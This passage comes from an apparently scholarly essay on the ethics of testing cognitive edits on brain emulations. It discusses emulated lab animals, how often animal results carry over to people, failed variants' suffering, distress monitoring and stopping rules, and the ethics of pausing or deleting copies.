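A partial brain may also be harder to interpret than a whole one. On 16 September 2026, *Nature* published an experiment by Kaganovsky and colleagues, who bred mice in which much of the cortex and hippocampus never developed, reducing their brain tissue by about half. Soon after birth, the researchers transplanted four human cortical organoids into the empty space, where they grew and connected with the mouse's nervous system.

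Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, notes that nothing so far suggests these mice gained human-like abilities. He worries that they might suffer more than ordinary mice, or suffer just as much but lose the usual ways of showing it. They pulled away from heat and touch much as other mice did, but this reflex is weak evidence of how pain feels. Lavazza cites Farahany and Anil Seth's observation that the mice also spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber, a standard sign of anxiety. Deeper parts of the brain may contribute to conscious pain, so removing cortex may not remove the pain. Similarly, if a team deleted an emulation's speech areas, the emulation would stop complaining but might still be in distress.

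### Can a model be informative without being a subject?

The less of a mind a model has, the less it can show about how to enhance one. The argument runs as follows:

1. To find out whether an edit improves a mental ability, the team must run a model that has that ability.
2. The abilities most worth improving, such as working memory and judgement, depend on many parts of the brain working together.
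3. So a model that can show whether the edit works must reproduce much of a working brain.
4. A model that does so has a real chance of being conscious.
5. So a test that can show whether the edit works has a real chance of creating a subject.

Working memory is probably too entangled with other abilities for the synapses behind it to form a separate unit that the team could test alone. If they did form one, Premise 2 would fail.

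Premise 4 is false if integrated information theory is right and the team uses ordinary computers. The team could then run complete emulations and learn all it wanted without hurting anyone. But to justify this, it would have to be very sure of a contested theory, even while its variants begged it to stop. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the theory, and gives even odds that emulations are conscious if it is wrong, should still put the chance that they are conscious at about 5 per cent.

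The team could also try to build an emulation without whatever makes a brain conscious. Global workspace theory, which Bradley and Saad describe as arguably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, holds that a brain is conscious because it broadcasts information to many systems at once. However, anything a person holds in working memory is available for speech, planning and recall, so removing the broadcast would probably remove the ability the team wants to improve. An AI system that only imitated the volunteer's behaviour would not help either, because it would have no synapses to strengthen.

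The clearest exceptions to Premise 1 are edits to early sensory processing. Suppose an edit is meant to help people see faint contrasts. The team could run a model of the retina alone, show it images and measure whether its output distinguishes light from dark more reliably. It knows in advance what a better signal would look like, so the test doesn't require anyone to see the images. Flies offer even better examples. Mineault describes the repeating connections behind a fly's eye as similar to an image-recognition network, and says that wiring largely determines what such circuits do. In the mammalian cortex, much of a circuit's function comes from learning, which makes it harder to interpret in isolation.

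An isolated circuit also needs realistic input. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that brains do not function in isolation, and the same is true of their parts. The team could run one unedited emulation, record the signals that reach a particular circuit and replay them to thousands of edited versions of it. This would involve one possible subject instead of thousands. The method suits the retina, which receives little input from the rest of the brain. It is poorly suited to working memory, because an edited circuit would change the activity of other regions, which would then send back signals that differ from the recording.

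Testing isolated circuits can still reduce the number of variants in the working-memory search. If an edit causes seizure-like firing in a small patch of simulated cortex, the team can reject it without running a variant. Ruling out 150 of the 200 candidates this way would cut the first round from 4,000 runs to 1,000. The tests would not show which of the remaining 50 improve memory. The mutant mice with memory problems would have looked promising in these tests because their synapses strengthened more than normal.

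Even an edit to the retina eventually needs a trial in a whole brain, to find out whether the stronger signal is useful or causes headaches. Edits to mood or motivation need whole-brain trials much earlier, because testing a circuit may show that an edit changes how certain neurons fire, but if the aim is to make people calmer, the team has to find out how the variant feels.

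## Experiments on emulated animals and what they show about people

Drug developers usually try a compound on animals before they give it to people. The working-memory team could likewise test its edits on emulated mice before it runs copies of its volunteers. If those mice can suffer, the team needs a justification for using them. The usual justification for animal experiments is that they produce useful knowledge, and how useful it is here depends on how well results from mice predict what an edit will do to a person.

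### The three Rs and an emulated mouse

According to *Research ethics in animal models*, the best-known rules for animal research are the three Rs, from a 1959 book by William Russell and Rex Burch. Replacement means preferring methods that use no animals. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals, and refinement means limiting the animals' pain and distress and improving their lives in the laboratory. In the United Kingdom, as *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains, the project, the laboratory and every researcher and technician need licences, and each project application must include a cost-benefit assessment. The licensing rules cover experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods, so they probably would not cover an emulated mouse.

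Replacing a living mouse with an emulated one in a painful experiment does not prevent suffering if the emulation can also suffer. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, describes a perfect software copy as "the ideal lab animal", but his rule is to treat an emulation like its original. Under that rule, an experiment that is too painful for a living mouse is also too painful for the copy.

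Nobody knows whether emulated mice would feel anything, so the ethics of replacing living mice with them depends partly on how many are used. Harvard Political Review mentions the prospect of studying thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Suppose a laboratory replaces 50 living mice with 5,000 emulated ones, each of which would suffer as much as a living mouse if it could suffer at all. If there is a 1 per cent chance that emulated mice can suffer, the expected number of suffering mice is 50, the same as before. If the chance is higher, the swap increases expected suffering.

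Researchers would also need live animals to build the emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a 2013 talk in which Sandberg noted that laboratories can't move animal tests into software until they have accurate simulations, which will probably take tests on living animals to develop. Researchers would have to kill at least one mouse to scan its brain, and record from living ones to check the model. This harm might be small compared with the harm avoided if the finished emulation felt nothing and replaced living mice for decades. But if the emulation could suffer, researchers would have harmed living animals to create more subjects.

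Reduction is easier in one way, because the team can compare edited and unedited copies of the same mouse and detect an effect with fewer runs than it would need with unrelated mice. But extra runs are easy to add, so the team would have to reduce subject-years, the total time lived across all runs, rather than the number of mice. One scanned mouse, restarted 1,000 times for a month each, would count as one animal but live through 83 years.

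Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers as a refinement. These would suit many experiments, but a team that blocked pain in mice that had extra NR2B would not have learned that the alteration made some pain worse.

### Weighing harm against benefit

A laboratory could follow all three Rs and still run a pointless experiment. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* points out that Russell and Burch did not conceive them as ethical principles, although people now use them alongside a harm-benefit analysis to justify experiments. The analysis compares the harm to the animals with the expected benefit, which is often hard to determine. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* lists a scheme from 1992 that scores an experiment from 1 to 5 on its aim and its realistic chance of achieving it. Another, from 1991, grades benefits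 as low, medium or high without defining the boundaries between grades.

The working-memory team doesn't need mice with better memories, but the mouse trials would help it if they kept harmful edits away from copies of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the team's 200 candidate edits would harm a person. The team tries each edit on 20 emulated mice and drops every edit that harms them. If the mouse trials catch 60 per cent of the harmful edits and wrongly reject 20 per cent of the harmless ones, the team drops 36 harmful edits and 28 harmless ones. The share of harmful edits among the remaining candidates falls from 30 per cent to 18 per cent. Since the team would have tried each edit on 20 human copies, dropping the 36 harmful ones spares 720 human copies from a harmful edit.

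If the mouse trials rejected harmful and harmless edits equally often, the share would stay at 30 per cent. The team could have done as well by dropping edits at random, so the mice would have suffered for no benefit.

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia propose a stricter framework of six principles. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* explains that three of them concern social benefit. There must be no way to answer the research question without animals, the research must bring a net benefit, and its value must justify the harm to the animals. The other three protect the animals' welfare. Researchers must cause no unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs, and keep any harm within an upper limit.

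The first principle would require the team to learn what it could from isolated circuits before running a whole emulated mouse. The next two principles depend on whether the results carry over to people. The team would have to stop each run once it had its answer, to avoid unnecessary harm. It would also have to meet an emulated mouse's basic needs by simulating a body and a world with food, warmth, nesting material and probably other mice.

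The upper limit makes the framework stricter than simply weighing harms against benefits, because even a large benefit would not normally justify severe and prolonged suffering. For an emulation, the team would have to measure how long suffering lasts in the mouse's subjective time. If a mouse running at a hundred times normal speed were distressed throughout a two-day weekend while the staff were away, it would suffer for 200 days.

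### How often animal results carry over

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, measured how often treatments progress from animal studies to use in people. They collected 122 systematic reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments. For each treatment, they looked for the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomised trial and any regulatory approval. Of the 281 treatments first tested on animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40 per cent a randomised trial and 5 per cent approval. Those that reached these stages took a median of 5, 7 and 10 years respectively.

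Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so not all of the 95 per cent that were not approved had failed in people. Of those that reached a randomised trial, about one in eight were approved.

Ineichen and colleagues also compared results for 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Results were positive in 79 per cent of the animal studies, 62 per cent of the clinical studies and 50 per cent of the randomised trials. Pooling the comparisons for each treatment gave a ratio of 0.86, which they describe as 86 per cent concordance. The ratio compares how often animal and clinical studies come out positive, not how likely a positive result in animals is to hold up in people. If poor methods produce false positives in both, the ratio can be close to 1 for a treatment that doesn't work. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak methods in both animal studies and early human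 trials explain much of the gap between promising results and approvals.

Treatments for mental disorders are the category closest to an edit that changes how someone thinks, and they had the lowest ratio, 0.60. None of the 16 treatments old enough to count had been approved. The sample is small, but the true figures could be worse, because researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where a treatment has already translated to humans.

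Newer figures for rodents are no more encouraging. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, found that 20 per cent of 1,257 studies led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among 83 drugs with known outcomes, it counted three clear successes and another 29 that regulators approved for other uses. Researchers disagree about what to do with such numbers. *The 5% Problem* describes some who defend animal models as indispensable in particular fields, others who consider them scientifically exhausted, and many who cite the 5 per cent figure but continue their animal experiments.

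### The mice that learned faster

Regulators know what a stroke drug is supposed to do, but it is less obvious what counts as an improvement in memory. An example is the mice that Joe Tsien and colleagues described in 1999, which had extra NR2B, a subunit of the NMDA receptor. This receptor responds when two signals reach a synapse close together in time. Zhuo (2009) explains in *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* that the current through a receptor with NR2B fades three to four times more slowly than through one with NR2A, which partly replaces NR2B as an animal grows up. Extra NR2B should therefore help an adult mouse connect signals that arrive further apart, as young animals do.

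Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice* describes tests in which researchers let altered and ordinary mice explore two objects for five minutes, then replaced one of the objects several days later. The altered mice concentrated on the new object, while the ordinary mice divided their time evenly, as if they remembered neither. In a pool with a hidden ramp, the altered mice took three sessions to learn where the ramp was, and the ordinary mice took six.

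The researchers also gave the mice mild shocks in a chamber and put them back in it an hour, a day and ten days later. Each time, the altered mice showed more fear than the unaltered mice. When the researchers returned the mice to the chamber without further shocks, the altered mice were more frightened at first but calmed down sooner. Both results suggest that the altered mice learned better, but in the first case better learning also meant more fear.

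Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) discovered that these mice react more strongly to lasting pain, and reported it in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. When they injected formalin under the skin, the altered mice licked themselves more than ordinary mice did. Among the pain-related areas, the anterior cingulate and insular cortex in the forebrain had extra NR2B, but the spinal cord did not. Zhuo, who took part in both studies, reports that a second line of mice with extra NR2B did the same, so a peculiarity of one line probably doesn't explain the result. Inflammation also raises NR2B levels in the anterior cingulate of ordinary mice, and blocking NR2B there makes them less sensitive to pain. Tsien's alteration had strengthened a mechanism that serves both memory and chronic pain.

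The improvement in memory proved hard to repeat. Hoon (2011), in *The effect of manipulating the expression of the NR2B subunit*, tested mice from Tsien's line that a laboratory in Oxford had bred. Tsien's team had used only males, so Hoon included females, with 12 to 17 mice in each group for the pool test. The altered males took 39 seconds on average to find a hidden platform, compared with 54 seconds for ordinary males, but a difference of this size could easily have been chance. The altered females were slower than ordinary females, at 50 seconds compared with 32, and this difference was statistically significant. Hoon did not see this reversal between the sexes in a T-maze test of working memory. In a second batch of mice, altered and ordinary animals performed about equally well in the pool, although Hoon confirmed that the altered ones were still making extra NR2B.

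Hoon could not explain the discrepancy but suggested that the mice's housing might have contributed. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* makes this plausible. A more stimulating cage did not improve the altered mice's performance in tests of fear learning, apparently because the alteration already provided the benefit that ordinary mice get from stimulation. The cage did help them recognise objects for up to a week instead of three days. An edit tested on mice in unstimulating cages might therefore look more effective than it would be in a person with a stimulating job.

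### Which problems an emulation would solve

Emulated mice would make some of these uncertainties easier to resolve. If Hoon had tested four times as many males and found the same 15-second difference, chance would have been an unlikely explanation. A team with emulated mice could run that many at little extra cost. Software could also assign the edits at random and hide them from whoever scored the results, precautions that Ineichen and colleagues found missing from many animal studies. If another laboratory doubted a result, it could rerun the same file in the same simulated pool, without differences in cages affecting the outcome.

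But extra copies of one mouse don't make a sample more varied, just as extra copies of one volunteer don't. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, checking the traced connections by hand would add $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Better software should lower the cost, but the first teams would probably have very few scanned mice to copy. If a team's only scan came from a male, it could run thousands of experiments without discovering that an edit made females slower.

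Strict control can also make results less useful. Researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, but stroke patients tend to be old and have several illnesses. Ineichen and colleagues note that drugs that work across a range of laboratory settings tend to do better in people. The working-memory team should therefore vary its mice's ages, health and surroundings. This would make the results more reliable but cause more suffering, because some of the mice would be old, ill or stressed.

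However well an experiment on an emulated mouse is controlled, its results may not hold for people. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked well in animals and in people, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect because it comes from a virus that rodents don't carry. An accurate emulation of a mouse would not have revealed it either. Differences between the brains themselves could also hide harm. A person has more than 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, and an edit that is harmless in a mouse's brain might disturb a process that exists only in a human one.

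Mice also lack many of the abilities that the team wants to improve or protect. Remembering where a platform is has something in common with following a long argument, but a mouse's improvement at the first may not show whether a person would improve at the second. Someone planning to use emulations to make AI safer would especially want to know whether an edit weakens a person's honesty or loyalty to other people, and neither can be tested in mice.

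A mouse also cannot describe what an edit feels like. Suppose an edited volunteer could hold nine items in mind but could not stop rehearsing them. The volunteer could report this, but a mouse with the same problem might do well in the maze and show no sign of it. An emulation would let the team record every simulated neuron, far more than anyone can record in a living mouse. To find distress in those recordings, though, the team would need to know what distress looks like in the brain, and the best way to learn that is from subjects who can talk.

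The mouse trials would therefore be more useful for rejecting edits than for approving them. If an edit gives mice seizures, the team has a good reason not to try it on a person, but the team learns much less if the mice seem fine.

### Emulated monkeys and the abolitionist objection

Emulated monkeys could take tests much closer to the ones the volunteers would take, because monkeys can remember a picture during a delay and learn fairly complicated rules. Geneticists have already made living monkeys that carry a human brain gene.

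The abilities that make monkeys informative also give them more ways to suffer. A monkey that remembers yesterday's session may dread today's, and one with lasting attachments may miss its companions. But monkeys are more useful than mice only for some questions. Mice may be enough to show that an edit causes seizures, and neither animal can report a change in its values. Using monkeys for either purpose would be morally worse and add little information. The case for using them is strongest when an edit affects an ability that monkeys have and mice lack, such as following a rule that changes partway through a task. Even then, the team would have to expect the trials to spare human copies enough harm to outweigh the harm to the monkeys.

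Abolitionists reject this kind of weighing because they believe that animals are not resources for people's projects, and that no benefit to humans makes it acceptable to harm them in an experiment. The philosopher Peter Singer bases his opposition on interests rather than rights. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* explains that he gives the same interests the same weight in any species, and concludes that animal research is difficult to justify. On his view, the team may compare the suffering of mice with that of human copies, but it can't give a mouse's pain less weight just because of its species.

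*Toward an integrated ethical review process* comes close to abolition by proposing that researchers use animals only in procedures that are relevant and beneficial to the animals. Where possible, the animals that bear the harm should be the ones that stand to gain. An edit to relieve chronic pain in mice might meet this standard, but the working-memory edit would not, because the mice would bear the risks of improving people's memory.

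Defenders of animal trials can reply that someone has to be the first to test each edit. In the earlier example, without the mice, the team would try another 36 harmful edits on 720 copies of its volunteers, who could suffer at least as much and would understand more of what was happening to them. An abolitionist might answer that people, unlike mice, may be able to consent to the risk. The example also assumed that trials on mice would catch 60 per cent of the harmful edits. That might be realistic for seizures, but the record of animal research on mental disorders gives little reason to expect it for changes in mood or judgement. The defenders' reply is therefore a much better argument for trials that look for gross damage than for subtle personality tests on thousands of mice.

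Another reply is that banning animal experiments now would also stop work on emulations, which might one day make living laboratory animals unnecessary. This argument is good only if emulated animals feel nothing or if laboratories treat them much better than living ones. Abolitionists would still object to harming the living mice that researchers need to build the first emulation.

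## The suffering of failed variants and how to limit it

A failed variant is a copy damaged or distressed by its edit. In the earlier example, 24 harmful edits would still reach human trials after the mouse trials and affect 480 copies of the volunteers. The team can't avoid every failure, because the trials exist to find out which edits fail. But it can try to make failures rarer, shorter and less painful.

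### How a variant can suffer

A variant could be in pain even if its simulated body were healthy. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) mentions patients who developed severe pain after damage to the back of the insula (a region folded inside the cortex) and the tissue next to it. One of them killed himself to stop the pain. An edit that disturbed the same circuits might cause similar pain in a variant.

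A variant could also be confused or terrified. Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) describes a suffering mind as one that is losing control and cannot distance itself from a bad state it experiences as its own. Its examples include depressive rumination and the intrusive thoughts of people with severe insomnia. The working-memory edit could plausibly cause something similar, since an edit that helps a brain hold on to a phone number may also make it harder to let go of a worry.

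Metzinger warned against building impaired minds in 2003. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined scientists asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits and study how they developed. He hoped that no ethics committee in a democracy would approve this. But he argued that the first conscious machines could be much like those infants, because they would have all kinds of deficits, feel them, and have nobody to represent them.

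Metzinger now wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument for the ban unsound because it rests on a category error. However, the comparison with the infants only requires assuming that the machine is conscious. It fits the working-memory variants imperfectly, because they start as copies of healthy adults. They would probably have fewer deficits than Metzinger feared, but they would remember the abilities they had lost. For example, a variant of a mathematician might recognise one of her own proofs but be unable to follow it.

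Some variants might enter states that no human has ever been in. To show how "alien harms" are possible, Bradley and Saad point to bats, whose sonar may give them experiences that people can't imagine. A variant made with one small edit to a volunteer would probably have more humanlike feelings than Emma, but the risk would grow as the team combined edits. A variant in such a state might have no words for it.

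### Painkillers and removing pain

Pain from the body is the easiest kind to prevent, because a simulated body sends pain signals only if its programmers include them. *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) describes two people who had never felt pain because a mutation disabled a channel in the nerves outside their brains. Their sense of touch was normal. Experimenters could leave out a variant's bodily pain signals without altering its brain, but this would not prevent pain that starts in the brain.

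For that kind of pain, the team could try the virtual painkillers that Sandberg suggested for mice. It might make the simulated opioid receptors respond as if morphine were present, but only in chosen regions, so that the variant did not become drowsy. According to MacSurfer, Sandberg hopes that virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones. MacSurfer also reports the argument that anyone who can build a brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. But people could copy a brain without understanding it, and there may be no pain centre to bypass.

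The best evidence for this is a patient known as Roger. When he was 28, an infection destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and his entire amygdala. Many neuroscientists thought that these regions made pain unpleasant. At 55, Roger put a hand into water at 0 °C on four days. He kept it there for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings peaked at 10 out of 10 in three of the trials and 8.7 in the fourth.

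Feinstein and colleagues conclude that people can suffer from pain without these regions, which may regulate pain more than they produce it. The evidence is inconclusive because it comes from one patient, Roger, whose brain had 27 years to reorganise. But a team that deleted the same regions to spare a variant pain might make the pain worse.

Metzinger suggests a more general approach. He argues that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

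- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can be in states that it experiences as bad.
- It experiences those states as simply real, and not as representations that its own brain has produced.

If Metzinger is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four conditions. But each condition may be part of what the team wants to test. Removing consciousness would probably remove working memory too. A variant with no model of itself couldn't report how an edit felt, and a variant that never felt bad might not care about its mistakes. Blocking the fourth condition might leave more of the mind intact, but Metzinger cites a warning by Agarwal and Edelman that doing so would give the system more to compute and could make it less efficient. Bradley and Saad likewise expect that an emulation with a disabled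 pain centre would function worse.

Roger had severe amnesia, but his attention and working memory were normal, which shows that the damage need not be total. The team might therefore find a way to reduce distress without affecting working memory. Its results would then apply to minds with reduced distress, so it would have to test the edit again on variants with ordinary feelings before giving it to emulated researchers who had them.

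### Watching for distress

If the team can't prevent distress, it can try to detect it and pause the variant. Software would have to do this, because people are too slow. If a variant runs at a hundred times human speed and a technician takes ten minutes to notice its distress, the variant suffers for almost 17 subjective hours. A program that reacts within a second would reduce that to less than two subjective minutes.

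The program could look for the brain activity that accompanies pain in ordinary people, which scans show in a set of regions that neuroscientists call the pain matrix. But a program that watched only the three regions Roger had lost would have missed his pain.

Known signs can also produce false alarms. Salomons and colleagues pricked the hands of their two pain-free subjects and four controls 24 times each while scanning their brains. Both groups felt the pricks about equally strongly, but the controls rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, while the pain-free subjects felt none. The pain matrix was active in everyone, with no significant difference between the groups. With only six people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

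In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager also objected that Salomons and colleagues should have measured how brain activity changed as the pricks became more painful. In his view, certain patterns of activity within the regions are specific to pain, even if the regions themselves are not. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* gives a reason to be careful about measuring only the strength of the response, which depends on novelty, expectation and attention and does not always match how much something hurts.

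People's brains differ in how they represent pain, as NCCIH's *New Research Shows Variation Among Individuals in Brain Representations of Pain* reports from data on 404 people. An emulation team could account for these differences by causing mild pain to an unedited copy of each volunteer and recording the pattern. But editing changes the brain, so the recorded pattern may not identify pain in the edited variant. Bradley and Saad warn that monitoring becomes unreliable once an emulation's states fall outside the normal human range, and failed variants are the most likely to have such states.

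The team should also give variants a way to stop the run and ask them how they feel, because a variant can report a kind of distress that no program would detect. But a variant may be too confused to answer, or the edit may have changed what it is willing to admit, so the safest policy is to pause whenever its words, behaviour or brain activity suggest distress.

This policy would cause many false alarms. Suppose 10 variants in 1,000 are distressed, and the program pauses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It then pauses 9 distressed variants and 99 others. The team has to restart all 108 to ask whether they are distressed, so the nine suffer a little longer. That still seems better than leaving them to finish a month-long run.

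Alarms can also mislead the team if it uses them to choose edits. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not it prevents the suffering. A well-meaning team could do this by accident if it adjusts an edit until the alarms stop, since the final edit may be harmless or may cause harm the alarms can't detect. An independent check that isn't used to choose edits would help distinguish these cases.

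### When to stop testing an edit

Short runs limit how long a failed variant can suffer. A team could run the first copy for an hour, the next for a day and later ones for a month, but it would still miss harms that take more than a month to appear.

The order of the runs determines how many variants suffer. Suppose an edit severely distresses half its subjects. If the team runs 20 copies at the same time, it should expect 10 victims. If it runs one copy at a time and abandons the edit at the first severe distress, it will almost certainly have one victim. In general, if an edit harms a fraction p of its subjects and the team plans n runs, the expected numbers of victims are

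together: n × p

one at a time: 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The second expression is also the chance that the team rejects the edit, so the rule will sometimes reject edits that rarely cause harm. An edit that harms only 1 per cent of its subjects has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of harming someone in 20 runs and being abandoned.

That may be a small loss, because the team's final safety standard is 1 serious harm in 1,000 runs, and an edit ten times as dangerous would almost certainly fail the full test later. The rule rejects only 2 per cent of edits that harm exactly 1 subject in 1,000. But the team does lose some edits that it could have refined.

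The loss is greater if some copies break down for reasons unrelated to the edit. Suppose 1 copy in 100 panics on discovering that it is a copy. The rule would then reject 18 per cent of harmless edits. The team could wait for a second breakdown before rejecting an edit, which would cut false rejections to just under 2 per cent. But an edit that distresses half its subjects would then harm two copies before the team stopped, instead of one.

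Running copies one at a time takes longer, but the team can save most of that time by running them in increasingly large groups. It could run 1 copy, then 2, then 4, then the remaining 13, and stop after any group in which a copy is severely distressed. An edit that distresses half its subjects would then harm 1.3 copies on average, and a safe edit would need 4 rounds instead of 20. All these figures assume that the team recognises severe distress and that the distress appears before the next round begins.

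### Caring for damaged variants

Some variants will still be damaged when their run ends. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed brain scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of", and flawed edits could do the same. MercatorNet quotes his argument that we may not pull the plug on an emulation if we may not do so to a person in the same condition. He expected this could leave us with a large number of emulated "patients". Koene (2025) counts discarding imperfect emulations among the key ethical issues in the field.

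If a tenth of the 4,000 variants in the first round needed lasting care, and each lived for another 50 subjective years, together they would live 20,000 subject-years, 60 times as much experience as the round itself. They would need pleasant surroundings and company, and the team would have to slow them to human speed if the variants wanted to talk to people outside.

Undoing the edit may not cure the variant, even though the team knows exactly which connections it changed. The variant's brain has kept learning since then, and other connections may have adapted to the edit. Removing it would be another experiment on someone who is already unwell. The team could instead restart the volunteer's checkpoint, which would produce a healthy copy but would not help the damaged one.

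A company that runs out of money can't keep its promises to its variants, however kind its staff are. Chomanski argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. One institutional solution would be to require the company to put money for its variants' lifelong care in an outside fund before the first run. This would also give the team a financial reason to avoid failures.

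### Whether later happiness makes up for suffering

The team might hope to compensate a variant for a bad month by giving it a delightful life afterward. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, compares this idea with carbon offsetting, in which a passenger pays someone to plant trees to make up for a flight. He rejects it in its simple form. Parents who give their child eight very happy years, then have him painlessly killed so that they can afford a boat, can't defend this by saying that his happiness outweighed the harm.

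One reply is that a harm can be acceptable if it is inseparable from a benefit. A rescuer who cracks someone's ribs while giving CPR has done nothing wrong. The team might say the same of harm to its variants, because they would never have existed without the trial. Schwitzgebel answers that a couple who killed their child could not excuse themselves by saying they had him only on condition that they could kill him. People who create someone must care for him, whatever they had planned. The comparison with CPR also fails because the rescuer acts for the patient's own sake, while the trial is mainly for the benefit of others.

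Schwitzgebel does accept a modest version. If people have given an AI system an extremely happy life, they may be entitled to ask it for a moderately unpleasant favour. The favour could be long, boring memory tests and perhaps a headache, but hardly a month of terror. Compensation may also be impossible for the variants that need it most, if the edit has damaged their ability to enjoy anything.

Bradley and Saad add that developers probably wouldn't pay for compensation, just as many shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that lived well. They also argue that a benefit to one individual does not compensate another. If someone steals from you, their generous gift to a stranger does not make up for it. Copies of one volunteer are more closely connected than strangers, but a failed variant still gains nothing when the next copy is happy. Someone who cares only about the total of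 happiness and suffering could accept the trade. Bradley and Saad take this as a reason to reject this simple form of utilitarianism.

### Erasing the memory of suffering

The team could also delete a variant's memory of a bad run, though Roger's case suggests that this would not make the run itself less painful. His amnesia was so severe that the researchers repeated the rating instructions every 30 seconds, yet he still found the cold water unbearable.

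Erasing a memory can prevent later harm, such as nightmares or dread of the next trial. Suppose a variant spends one month in distress at an intensity of 0.5, where 1 is severe suffering, and the memory would then trouble it for a year at 0.1. The month is equivalent to about 0.04 years of severe suffering and the aftermath to 0.1 years, so erasing the memory after the first month would prevent about 70 per cent of the total, but none of the suffering during that month.

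The method matters too. Removing the memory may help the variant that suffered, but restarting an earlier checkpoint gives that variant no relief.

Erasure also makes it easier to repeat the harm. A variant that remembers a terrible month can describe it and refuse to go through another. If the team deletes the memory without telling the variant what happened, the team can put it through the same month again, and the variant won't know it has a reason to object.

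## Deleting, pausing and storing test copies

When a month-long trial run ends, the team has to decide what to do with the variant that lived through it. Keeping it running costs money, so the team will usually want to stop it. How much the variant loses by being stopped depends on which files the team keeps.

To pause a variant, the team saves its current state and stops the program. When the program restarts, the variant continues the same thought. It has lost no experience, although it may have missed events outside. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a similar pause in surgery, in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10 °C, which halts all communication between neurons, and stop its blood flow for an hour. The patient then meets most of the legal requirements for death, but the surgeons have not killed the patient if they warm them up again.

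Storing a variant means pausing it with no set date for restarting it. If someone restarts it after a century, it will have lost none of its own life, but it will have missed a century of other people's lives. If nobody ever restarts it, it loses the same future it would have lost if the team had deleted it.

If the team restores an earlier checkpoint but keeps the variant's latest state, it has only paused the variant and started another copy. If it overwrites the latest state, it erases everything the variant has lived through since the checkpoint, as deletion would, but someone with most of the variant's memories is now running. Deleting a copy whose original is still alive also leaves someone with most of the deleted copy's memories, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

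### Why a painless deletion might be bad

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. A team can delete a paused copy without the copy noticing, so deletion need not cause suffering. There are three main accounts of what would still be bad about deletion for the copy.

The deprivation account, which Bradley and Saad trace to a 1970 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, holds that death is bad because it takes away the good things a person would otherwise have had. The desire account holds that death is bad because it prevents people from getting what they want. The connection account holds that what matters in survival is having a successor with one's memories, plans and character, and that death is bad because it leaves none.

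The team makes three unedited copies of one volunteer and deletes one after a minute, one after a month and one after ten years, while the original lives on. The accounts lead to different verdicts on these deletions.

On the deprivation account, all three deletions are serious, because each copy could have had decades of life and gains nothing from the good things that happen to the original. The one-minute copy may lose the most, because it has the most life ahead of it. Bradley and Saad add that death could deprive an emulation of much more than it deprives a human, since software might live indefinitely. The team chose to run the copy for only a month and could change that plan, so the plan doesn't show that the copy had no future to lose.

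The desire account implies that deleting a copy is worse the longer it has run. A one-minute-old copy wants what the original wants. If it wants its daughter to be happy and its book finished, the original can see to both, but can't satisfy the copy's wish to go on living. After a month, the copy may want to see a friend it made in the simulation, and after ten years it may have plans the original has never heard of.

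The connection account gives a similar result. If the copy is deleted after a minute, the original has everything the copy had except one minute of memories. After a month, the loss resembles a month of amnesia. After ten years, the copy may have fallen in love and changed its mind about politics, and the original resembles only the person the copy used to be. If the copy ran at a hundred times human speed, those ten years would take about five weeks, so the original would hardly have changed and might not realise how much the copy had.

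The accounts therefore disagree most about very young copies. Editing a copy could also make it diverge from the original faster, so a month may matter more in the team's trials than it does here.

### When another copy survives

The best-known argument that little is lost comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the branch-line case, a machine scans a traveller on Earth without destroying him and builds a replica on Mars. The traveller then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit argued that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has the traveller's memories, loves his family and will finish his work. He accepted that it would be much less good if the two had lived apart for forty years. The Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly suggests judging a proposed method of brain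 uploading by whether what matters to the person persists, not whether the person survives.

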